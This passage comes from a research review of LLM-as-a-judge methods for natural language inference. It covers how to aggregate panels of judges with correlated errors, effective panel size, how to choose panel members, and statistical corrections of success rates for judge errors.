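If the judges' errors overlap in a regular way, a more sophisticated method than counting every judge's vote equally might correct for it. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method, accuracy weighting, and a method from investment portfolio theory that uses the correlations between judges' errors to give less weight to judges that duplicate one another.

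| Method | MNLI | SNLI | Abductive | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Correlation weights did best on three datasets but lost 2.5 points on abductive inference, so a researcher could not rely on them. The other two methods never gained more than 0.8 points.

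The table shows that mildly reweighting nine judges whose errors overlap recovers little. Kohli goes further, concluding that the problem is in the judges and that no weighting scheme can overcome it. But using the best judge alone is itself a weighting scheme, with all the weight on one judge, and on SNLI it gained 6.5 points over the majority vote. The weights based on raw accuracy were too nearly equal to have a similar effect.

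### The simulated independent panel

Kohli also estimated how accurate the nine judges would have been if their errors had not coincided:

1. Divide the items into three bins according to how much the annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and bin, record how often the judge gave each label when a particular label had the majority.
3. For each item, draw nine votes at random from those frequencies, each independently of the others, and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

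The simulated panels scored 94.0% on MNLI, 91.7% on SNLI and 96.3% on abductive inference. The real panel scored 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points lower. The bins account for shared difficulty, since judges tend to fail together on hard items even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to difficulty and most of the rest to dependence between the judges.

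Three bins are a crude measure of difficulty. The simulation treats all items that share a bin and a majority label as equally hard for a given judge, so within a bin, a judge is as likely to get an obvious contradiction wrong as a difficult one. The bins also reflect how much people disagree, which is only loosely related to what is hard for models. The correlation between disagreement among annotators and among the judges was 0.30. With ten bins, the share of the MNLI shortfall that Kohli could attribute to difficulty doubled to 13.5%.

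A different calculation assumes that each item has its own probability of being judged correctly, and that the nine judges are independent given that probability. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the panel's average accuracy and error correlation determine the distribution's shape. The predictions can then be compared with the panel's actual results on MNLI.

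| Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 28.8% | 29.0% |
| All nine judges wrong | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Majority right | 70.9% | 72.0% |

The fit is close, so the MNLI results are compatible with judges that have no dependence beyond the difficulty of each item. The models may still share habits. An item can be hard for all of them because its wording is ambiguous or because they all learned to overuse the label "contradiction," and the votes look the same either way. But the 22-point shortfall cannot be taken as the effect of similar training, since much of it could remain even with nine unrelated models if the same items were hard for all of them.

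Human annotators are a fairer standard for the models than perfect independence. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the annotators' votes and calculated the effective number of votes, which was 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on abductive inference. Although the draws for each item were independent, they counted as far fewer than ten votes because some items mislead more people than others. A panel of nine judges as varied as the annotators would count as about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for the nine models. The models' errors overlap more than people's, partly because people also make individual slips that nobody else repeats.

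Shared difficulty also limits what an unlimited number of judges could achieve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, modelled each judge as having a hidden score on every item, made up of a part common to all judges and a part of its own. A judge errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding judges averages out the individual parts but leaves the common part untouched, so the error rate cannot fall below

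Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Here ε is the error rate of each judge, ρ is the correlation between their hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate and correlation of Kohli's judges on MNLI correspond to a ρ of about 0.59, which gives a minimum error rate of about 28%. Even an infinite panel of such judges would be right only about 72% of the time, an accuracy that nine judges had already achieved. The formula assumes two labels and equally good judges, so it is only a rough guide to NLI.

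### Three ways of counting 32 judges

Li and colleagues measured a much larger panel on nearly the same items and obtained three different effective sizes.

| What the count compares | MNLI | SNLI | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Recovery of the human label distribution | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Diversity of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses Kohli's formula and implies mean error correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48. These are all higher than the correlation among Kohli's nine judges, so the 32 newer models were worth slightly fewer votes than the nine older ones. Models from the same developer cannot explain much of this correlation, since they make up only 42 of the 496 pairs.

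Li and colleagues measured how well the panel recovers the label distribution by comparing the panel's vote shares with the annotators' and calculating how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. On MNLI, the squared distance from the full distribution averages 0.454 for one person's label and half that, 0.227, for the combined labels of two people. The 32 judges averaged 0.197, so they did as well as about 2.3 people. This count can exceed the first because a judge that picks a popular minority label is wrong under the first count but still contributes something to the distribution. Adding more models like these 32 would never raise the MNLI figure above 2.4.

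The diversity count measures how similarly each pair of judges departs from the human votes. It is higher mainly because it squares each similarity before averaging, which shrinks moderate values (0.4 becomes 0.16). Applying the same step to plain right-or-wrong errors raises the MNLI count from 1.97 to 3.54 without using any information about the label distribution.

Squaring also removes the difference between judges that err in the same direction and judges that err in opposite directions. Li and colleagues give an example with two labels and annotators who are evenly divided on every item. In one panel of four judges, A always agrees with B and C always agrees with D, but the two pairs are unrelated. In another panel, the judges within each pair always disagree. Both panels have a diversity of 2, but the first is unanimous on half of the items, while the second always splits two to two,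 as the annotators do. A higher diversity count therefore does not guarantee better results.

The count based on right and wrong answers is the most relevant for a panel that returns one label per item, and it stays near two. The middle row matters if the panel's vote shares are meant to reflect human disagreement. The diversity row is useful for comparing panels but misleading if read as a number of votes.

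These accuracies are slightly more favorable to the panel than Kohli's results. All 32 judges together scored 68.6% on MNLI, 86.5% on SNLI and 93.0% on abductive inference, while the best single judges scored 72.0%, 85.3% and 93.5%. The panel did better only on SNLI, by just 12 items.

### Choosing the members

A panel can beat its best member if it leaves out the weaker judges. When Li and colleagues tried smaller panels, starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, the top five scored 73.25% on MNLI, more than the best single judge and 4.65 points more than all 32 together.

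However, the most accurate judges often duplicate one another. Three of the top five on MNLI were Kimi models from Moonshot AI. Li and colleagues therefore looked at every panel they could make by replacing at most two members of the original panel. In one search they picked the most diverse of the panels that were more accurate than the original, and in another they picked the most accurate panel.

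| Panel | Top judges | After swaps for diversity | Gain in diversity | After swaps for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 5 judges | 73.25% | 74.05% | 28% | 74.25% |
| MNLI, 7 judges | 72.15% | 72.35% | 25% | 74.50% |
| SNLI, 5 judges | 86.85% | 87.10% | 56% | 88.35% |
| SNLI, 7 judges | 85.90% | 87.00% | 52% | 88.60% |
| Abductive, 5 judges | 93.80% | 94.00% | 44% | 94.60% |
| Abductive, 7 judges | 93.90% | 94.00% | 43% | 94.60% |

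The swaps improved both measures in every case, and also in a further test on toxic comments. The judges added for diversity were not especially strong on their own. In the five-judge panel for MNLI, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked 18th and 24th, replaced Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus, ranked second and fifth. The new panels also matched the human label distribution more closely.

The gains in accuracy deserve little weight. Li and colleagues chose each panel from thousands of candidates and scored it on the same items, so luck probably raised the winner's score. When they repeated the diversity search on nearly all of ChaosNLI, with six of the models replaced, diversity still rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, or between half an item and four items. The safer conclusion is that a researcher can replace a redundant strong judge with a less similar,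 somewhat weaker one without visibly reducing accuracy.

Turkmen and colleagues give a more general rule for choosing models. They prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, they suggest adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the correct answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. On yes-or-no medical questions that had not been used to choose the models, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate.

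The new rule reduced errors only modestly. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, was wrong on about 16.9% of the questions. Adding four models chosen for accuracy did not lower that error rate, while adding four chosen by the new rule removed about one error in 28. The method also needs many labelled items, because the number of possible answer patterns grows quickly with the number of judges. Five judges choosing among three labels can produce 243 patterns, and nine can produce 19,683, far more than the 1,599 labelled MNLI items could cover.

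Pursuing diversity for its own sake worked badly. A rival rule that penalised similar answers picked GPT-5-chat and then Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, two models that were right only about two times in three, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Kim's results suggest why. One simple measure of diversity, the share of items that two models do not both get right, had a rank correlation of at least 0.967 with the models' average error rate across trios. Choosing a panel that scored high on it would therefore mostly mean choosing inaccurate models.

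In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for the opposite approach of keeping weak judges and correcting for their errors, because discarding a judge discards information. This study is separate from the one with 32 judges. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as useful as one right 70% of the time, once the researcher knows to reverse its answers. If the researcher knew exactly how every judge behaves, adding a judge could never make the best possible forecast worse.

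This argument concerns probabilities, not single labels. Before any correction, the five best judges scored 79.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, while the full panel of 38 scored 73.9%. Li then used half of the pairs to learn a correction that converts the panel's raw score into a better probability. With this correction, the full panel gave slightly better probabilities than the top five on all four datasets tested.

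The corrected results are too good to trust, though. For a plain majority vote, the correction raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. The correction used only the share of votes, so it could not distinguish a pair on which 60% of the judges were right from one on which 60% were wrong. The most likely explanation is that the data recorded the correct answer with the same code for every pair, so the correction could learn to always give that code. This does not undermine the theoretical argument, but the experiments do not show that keeping weak judges works in practice, and none of them involved NLI.

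If a researcher wants a panel at all, the evidence for NLI favours a small one whose judges are accurate and share few errors. Li and colleagues scored all 3.6 million possible panels of five or seven judges on MNLI, and none exceeded about 75.0%. In Chan and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-31B-it alone scored 75.05% with a prompt that defined the labels. The two studies used different prompts and item samples, but a better judge or a clearer prompt may well help more than adding four or six judges.

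## How a chosen judge performs on the texts it is used to score

Gemma-4-31B-it matched the majority label on 94.46% of the clear MNLI items, but people wrote those items. In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues used Gemma to score explanations written by language models, for which they had no reference labels. Control tests, a second judge and a small human check give some idea of Gemma's accuracy on these explanations, and the human check suggests it is considerably lower than on the MNLI items.

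### What changes between the test and the task

Gemma scores an explanation by checking two conditions. The first is that the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis, which Gemma has already labeled a contradiction of the premise alone. The second is that the explanation does not contradict the premise. A model wrote the explanation to avoid such a conflict. The test used to select the judge contained no pairs of either kind.

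A judge's score on MNLI gives little evidence of how it will handle the unusual questions such pairs can raise. In one pair, the premise is "Annette told me how you'd escaped", and the hypothesis is that the dog told the speaker. Qwen3-32B offered the explanation "Annette is a dog." Of the seven judges in the March version that scored this explanation, six found that it made the hypothesis follow, but only two found it compatible with the premise. Real dogs don't talk, but the explanation could fit the premise in a children's story.

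The conflicts are also harder than the selection items, with a mean agreement of 62% instead of at least 80%. Gemma classified only 195 of the 275 as contradictions. The experiment excluded the other 80, so its success rates cover only the contradictions that Gemma detected. The excluded pairs may be slightly easier to reconcile than the rest. In March, Chan and colleagues found that explanations succeeded less often on pairs that more annotators had called contradictions, though the rank correlation was only −0.23. If Gemma mostly missed the debatable pairs, the success rates are probably a little lower than they would be on all 275.

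### Explanations that ought to fail

A researcher can easily test a judge by giving it explanations that are known to be bad. Weak models produce some of these without being asked to. Qwen3.5-2B was asked to reconcile the premise that newspaper inserts cost 5 or 6 cents with the hypothesis that they cost $5. It repeated the $5 claim and added that low costs made it possible. Gemma judged that the hypothesis now followed, as it must when the explanation contains it, but rejected the explanation for contradicting the premise. Qwen3-0.6B also often repeated the hypothesis in March. The judges marked 52.87% of its non-thinking explanations as making the hypothesis follow, but only 8.64% as doing so without contradicting the premise.

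In a more systematic test, Chan and colleagues shuffled each model's explanations so that each was attached to an unrelated pair. The nine March judges accepted an average of between 0.6% and 1.7% of these, depending on which model had written them, compared with between 5.8% and 40.3% of the same models' explanations when attached to their original pairs. The judges therefore don't accept just any added sentence, but the test is easy because a judge could pass it by checking only whether the explanation was on the right subject.

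The later version tested Gemma on misleading explanations, and Gemma accepted 2% to 6% of them. This rate is still low, but both tests measure only wrongful acceptance, so a judge that rejected every explanation would score perfectly on both. To measure how often a judge rejects good explanations, researchers need a set of good ones, which so far only people can identify.

### Repeating the experiment with another judge

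Chan and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, using the 206 pairs that it labelled contradictory. Only two of the 26 success rates fell outside their original 95% confidence intervals, and the average change was 2.2 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, all in thinking mode, with Gemma's figure first and Sol's second.

| Explanations written by | No conflict with premise | Hypothesis follows | Success |
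|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.5% → 68.0% | 64.1% → 63.6% | 51.3% → 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.5% → 69.9% | 70.8% → 76.2% | 54.4% → 51.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.2% → 75.7% | 70.3% → 75.7% | 62.1% → 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.0% → 76.2% | 77.4% → 82.0% | 61.0% → 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 81.0% → 76.7% | 62.1% → 65.1% | 47.2% → 49.0% |

The two judges differ more than the success rates suggest. Sol found more conflicts with the premise than the other judge did for all 13 models in both modes, but in 22 of the 26 combinations of model and mode it also found that the hypothesis followed more often. These differences partly cancel out in the success rate, which requires both conditions to hold. The results of a study that reported only one condition would depend more on the choice of judge.

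Staying inside the interval is also a lenient standard, because most of the intervals are 10 to 14 points wide. Only the rates for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6 Luna, both in thinking mode, fell outside their intervals. Luna's new rate missed its interval by 0.04 points, while Gemma-4-12B's rate moved slightly more than Luna's but stayed inside its own.

The repeat shows no sign that Gemma scores its own explanations too high; if anything, it scored them slightly low. Sol's rates for these explanations were 0.5 points higher than Gemma's in non-thinking mode and 1.9 points higher in thinking mode, although across all 26 cases Sol's rates were 1.4 points lower on average.

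Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that either is right. Kohli's panel showed that judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. If two judges both accept a certain kind of bad explanation, their rates will be similar and inflated.

### The human check

Two people judged 104 of the explanations. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.427 between the two people, 0.374 between Gemma and the first, and 0.392 between Gemma and the second. Chan and colleagues conclude that Gemma agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is fair, but the two people did not agree very well.

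The human annotators gave the same verdict on 79 explanations, and Gemma matched that verdict on 65 of them (82.3%). Its reported precision was 0.571, meaning that the annotators accepted 57.1% of the explanations Gemma accepted. Its reported recall was 0.706, meaning that Gemma accepted 70.6% of the explanations the annotators accepted. Together, these figures imply that Gemma accepted 9 explanations the annotators rejected and rejected 5 they accepted.

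| | People: successful | People: unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: successful | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemma: unsuccessful | 5 | 53 | 58 |
| Total | 17 | 62 | 79 |

A judge that always answered "unsuccessful" would be right on 62 of the 79 explanations (78.5%), three fewer than Gemma. Gemma alone would be right on 12 explanations and the fixed answer alone on 9, a difference that could easily be chance. So the accuracy figure cannot show that Gemma is better than a fixed answer.

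Other figures from the same table show that Gemma can tell good explanations from bad. It accepted 71% of the explanations people accepted and 15% of those they rejected, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Its kappa with the shared verdict is 0.52. Still, people rejected 9 of the 21 explanations Gemma accepted.

The 15% is well above the rates in the control tests. With only 62 unsuccessful explanations, the true rate could be from about 8% to 25%, but even 8% exceeds the 2% to 6% for misleading explanations. The rate is probably higher because a model's unintended failures are more plausible than explanations chosen to fail. Control tests like these probably give a lower limit on how often a judge accepts bad explanations in normal use.

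The two people disagreed on the other 25 explanations, and the published agreement figures imply that one of them accepted 21 of these. Overall, that person accepted 38 of the 104 explanations (36.5%), the other person accepted 21 (20.2%), and Gemma accepted 31 (29.8%). Two careful people can therefore report success rates 16 percentage points apart for the same explanations, and Gemma's rate falls between theirs.

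### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A researcher who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true success rate from the rate measured with the judge. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

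Let θ be the true success rate and *p* the rate the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of successful explanations that it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of unsuccessful ones that it rejects. The judge accepts some explanations correctly and others by mistake, so

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Gathering the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), a step that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out. Solving for θ gives

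θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. In the human check, *q*₁ = 12/17 = 0.706 and *q*₀ = 53/62 = 0.855, so *J* = 0.561 and the correction is

θ = (*p* − 0.145) / 0.561

The formula gives 17/79 = 21.5% for the 79 explanations, as it should, where Gemma's rate was 21/79 = 26.6%. A researcher could also treat either person's verdicts on all 104 explanations as the truth. Gemma's sensitivity is 14/21 and its specificity 66/83 when judged against the stricter person, and 20/38 and 55/66 when judged against the more lenient one. The table shows all three corrections applied to success rates from the main experiment, in non-thinking mode.

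| Explanations written by | Gemma's rate | Corrected, shared verdicts | Corrected, stricter person | Corrected, more lenient person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.3% | −5.8% | −19.9% | −15.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 45.6% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 126.2% |

A success rate cannot be negative or above 100%, so some of the error rates behind these corrections must be wrong for these explanations. The table still shows how such a judge distorts its results. With the shared verdicts, the two kinds of mistake balance when the true rate is 33%. The judge overestimates lower rates, because there are more bad explanations to accept by mistake, and underestimates higher ones, because there are more good explanations to reject by mistake. This makes differences between models look smaller than they are.

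One reason to treat the corrected figures as an illustration is the small sample. Sensitivity was estimated from 17 explanations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 87%. Lee and colleagues' formula for the interval around a corrected rate includes this uncertainty. For Gemma's own explanations, it gives an interval of about 34% to 88%, compared with 38% to 52% before correction. Labelling more explanations would narrow the interval only up to a point. Even if the researcher knew both error rates exactly, 195 pairs would leave a margin of about 12 points either way, because dividing by *J* magnifies the ordinary sampling error.

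The other problem is that the 79 explanations leave out the quarter of the sample on which the two people disagreed, and the omitted explanations are probably the hardest to judge. On all 104 explanations, Gemma's *J* falls from 0.56 to 0.46 when measured against one person's judgments and to 0.36 against the other's.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, though the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

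The correction needs human labels, which could be used to estimate the success rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85%, and the advantage is greatest when about half of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, and Gemma doesn't meet it either, based on the figures from the human check. A judge that falls short can still be useful for comparing many models cheaply, but for a precise estimate of one model's success rate, it is better to have people label a random sample of its explanations.

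### When error rates depend on the writer

The correction still works if the explanations in use succeed more or less often than those in the labelled sample. But it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which researchers often have to assume. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94, for a *J* of 0.84. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but the labelled sample had no such pairs, and the researchers call the transfer "a plausible but untested assumption."

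*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on exam questions, with Gemma 4 31B as one of the judges. The judge marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler compared its marks with the correct ones. The last four columns give Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

| Subject | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers | True lead | Judge's raw marks | One correction for both | Separate corrections |
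|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

In biology, the judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, mainly because it accepted too many wrong ones. Its raw marks put the weaker model ahead by 11.5 points, and using the same correction for both models nearly doubled that false lead. A shared correction can't change the ranking because it stretches every model's score by the same factor. Separate corrections brought the estimate closer to the true gap, but with a *J* as low as 0.18, the confidence interval ran from −64 to +35 points.

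In mathematics, the judge scored both models almost equally well, but applying the same correction to both still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead when the two were practically tied. Small differences in the judge's error rates matter when models are this close. In the study by Chan and colleagues, several models have success rates within a few points of each other, and the human check is too small to give separate error rates for each.

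Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from people's labels and uses the judge only to refine them. People label a sample of one model's outputs, and the researcher calculates

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people accept 40% of a sample of explanations, while the judge accepts 50% of the sample and 46% of all the model's explanations. The sample was apparently a little better than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 40 + 0.5 × (46 − 50) = 38%. When the judge is poor, the method sets λ close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, the method identified the better model but estimated its lead at 13.7 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The method also requires people to label a sample of each model's explanations.

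### Judges for label-flipping tests

Researchers also use NLI judges to check whether a model's edit has changed the label of a text. One SNLI item pairs a premise about a church choir singing joyfully with the neutral hypothesis that the church has cracks in its ceiling. A model rewrote the hypothesis as "The church is completely empty and silent", which contradicts the premise. Researchers use such edits as training data.

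In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges on edits by five models, covering SNLI, film reviews and news topics. They also asked 90 people to label 45 edits for each combination of model and dataset. On SNLI, people found that every edit had flipped the label, whichever model wrote it, while the judges found far fewer flips. For the four judges that scored all five models' edits, the table shows the share of edits they judged to have flipped the label, averaged over the five models, and their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on ordinary SNLI items. FIZLE and FLARE are the two prompting methods that produced the edits.

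| Judge | F1 on SNLI | Flips found, FIZLE | Flips found, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88.6% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| BERT | 87.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 85.7% | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| Phi4-14B | 82.9% | 77.2% | 67.7% |

With FIZLE, the judges' ranking by number of flips found is the exact reverse of their ranking on ordinary SNLI items. FLARE shows no such pattern, and Mistral-Large drops from second place to last. Which judge comes closest to people therefore depends partly on how the models wrote the edits.

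Wang and colleagues compare judges by their relationship to the model that wrote the edits. For each kind of relationship, they divide the number of times a judge came closest to the human result by the number of times it was furthest away. They recommend judges from a different model family with no extra training on the dataset, which had the highest ratio, 2.17. The ratio was 0.83 for judges that shared the editing model's architecture but had learned from a stronger model's output, and 0.54 for independent judges trained on the dataset.

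The trained judges' low ratio may be due to their size and age rather than their training, since the only two were BERT and RoBERTa, which are small, older models. Still, the result is a reason for caution about choosing judges by their accuracy on a dataset they were trained on. A model can learn how annotators label SNLI's original sentences without learning to recognise when an edit changes the meaning.

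The human annotators may also have reported too many flips. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords influenced them. If so, some of the judges' apparent misses were correct. The human flip rate was 100% for all five models, which is suspiciously high, and agreement between annotators across the three datasets was only moderate (kappa 0.55).

### How much reliability varies between tasks

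Checking whether a source supports a summary or an answer is one of the most common uses of NLI judgments. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets. The measures gave conflicting results and often misestimated a system's overall accuracy. They were also biased against outputs that paraphrased the source heavily or drew on distant parts of it. A system that copies its source would therefore look more accurate than one that rewords it, even if both made the same number of errors.

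In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of 11 models with those of people on a wider range of tasks, using JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 labelled items. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on one test of whether a response followed instructions and below zero on some judgments about the safety of conversations. It was 0.72 on whether summaries were consistent with their sources, close to the 0.74 the researchers estimated for a single person against the combined human verdict.

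Part of JUDGE-BENCH comes closer to a controlled comparison, because people answered the same two questions about models' step-by-step reasoning on four kinds of problem. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.59 for school mathematics, 0.29 for both SNLI pairs and questions about numbers and facts in a passage, and 0.16 for common-sense reading questions. It went from fairly reliable to poor when only the subject of the reasoning changed. Scores also varied by model. On the SNLI reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B did best with 0.38, while Command R+ scored 0.03, barely better than chance. These models are now two years old, and newer judges may do better on all four kinds of problem.

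Bavaresco and colleagues also found that all the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. They suggest that models are biased towards text like their own. But the gap could also come from the tasks, since the human-written datasets include judgments of grammar and toxicity, while the machine-written ones include translations, summaries and chains of reasoning. To separate the two causes for NLI, researchers could have people and models write hypotheses for the same premises, collect labels for both sets, and compare a judge's accuracy across the sets on items with similar levels of human agreement.
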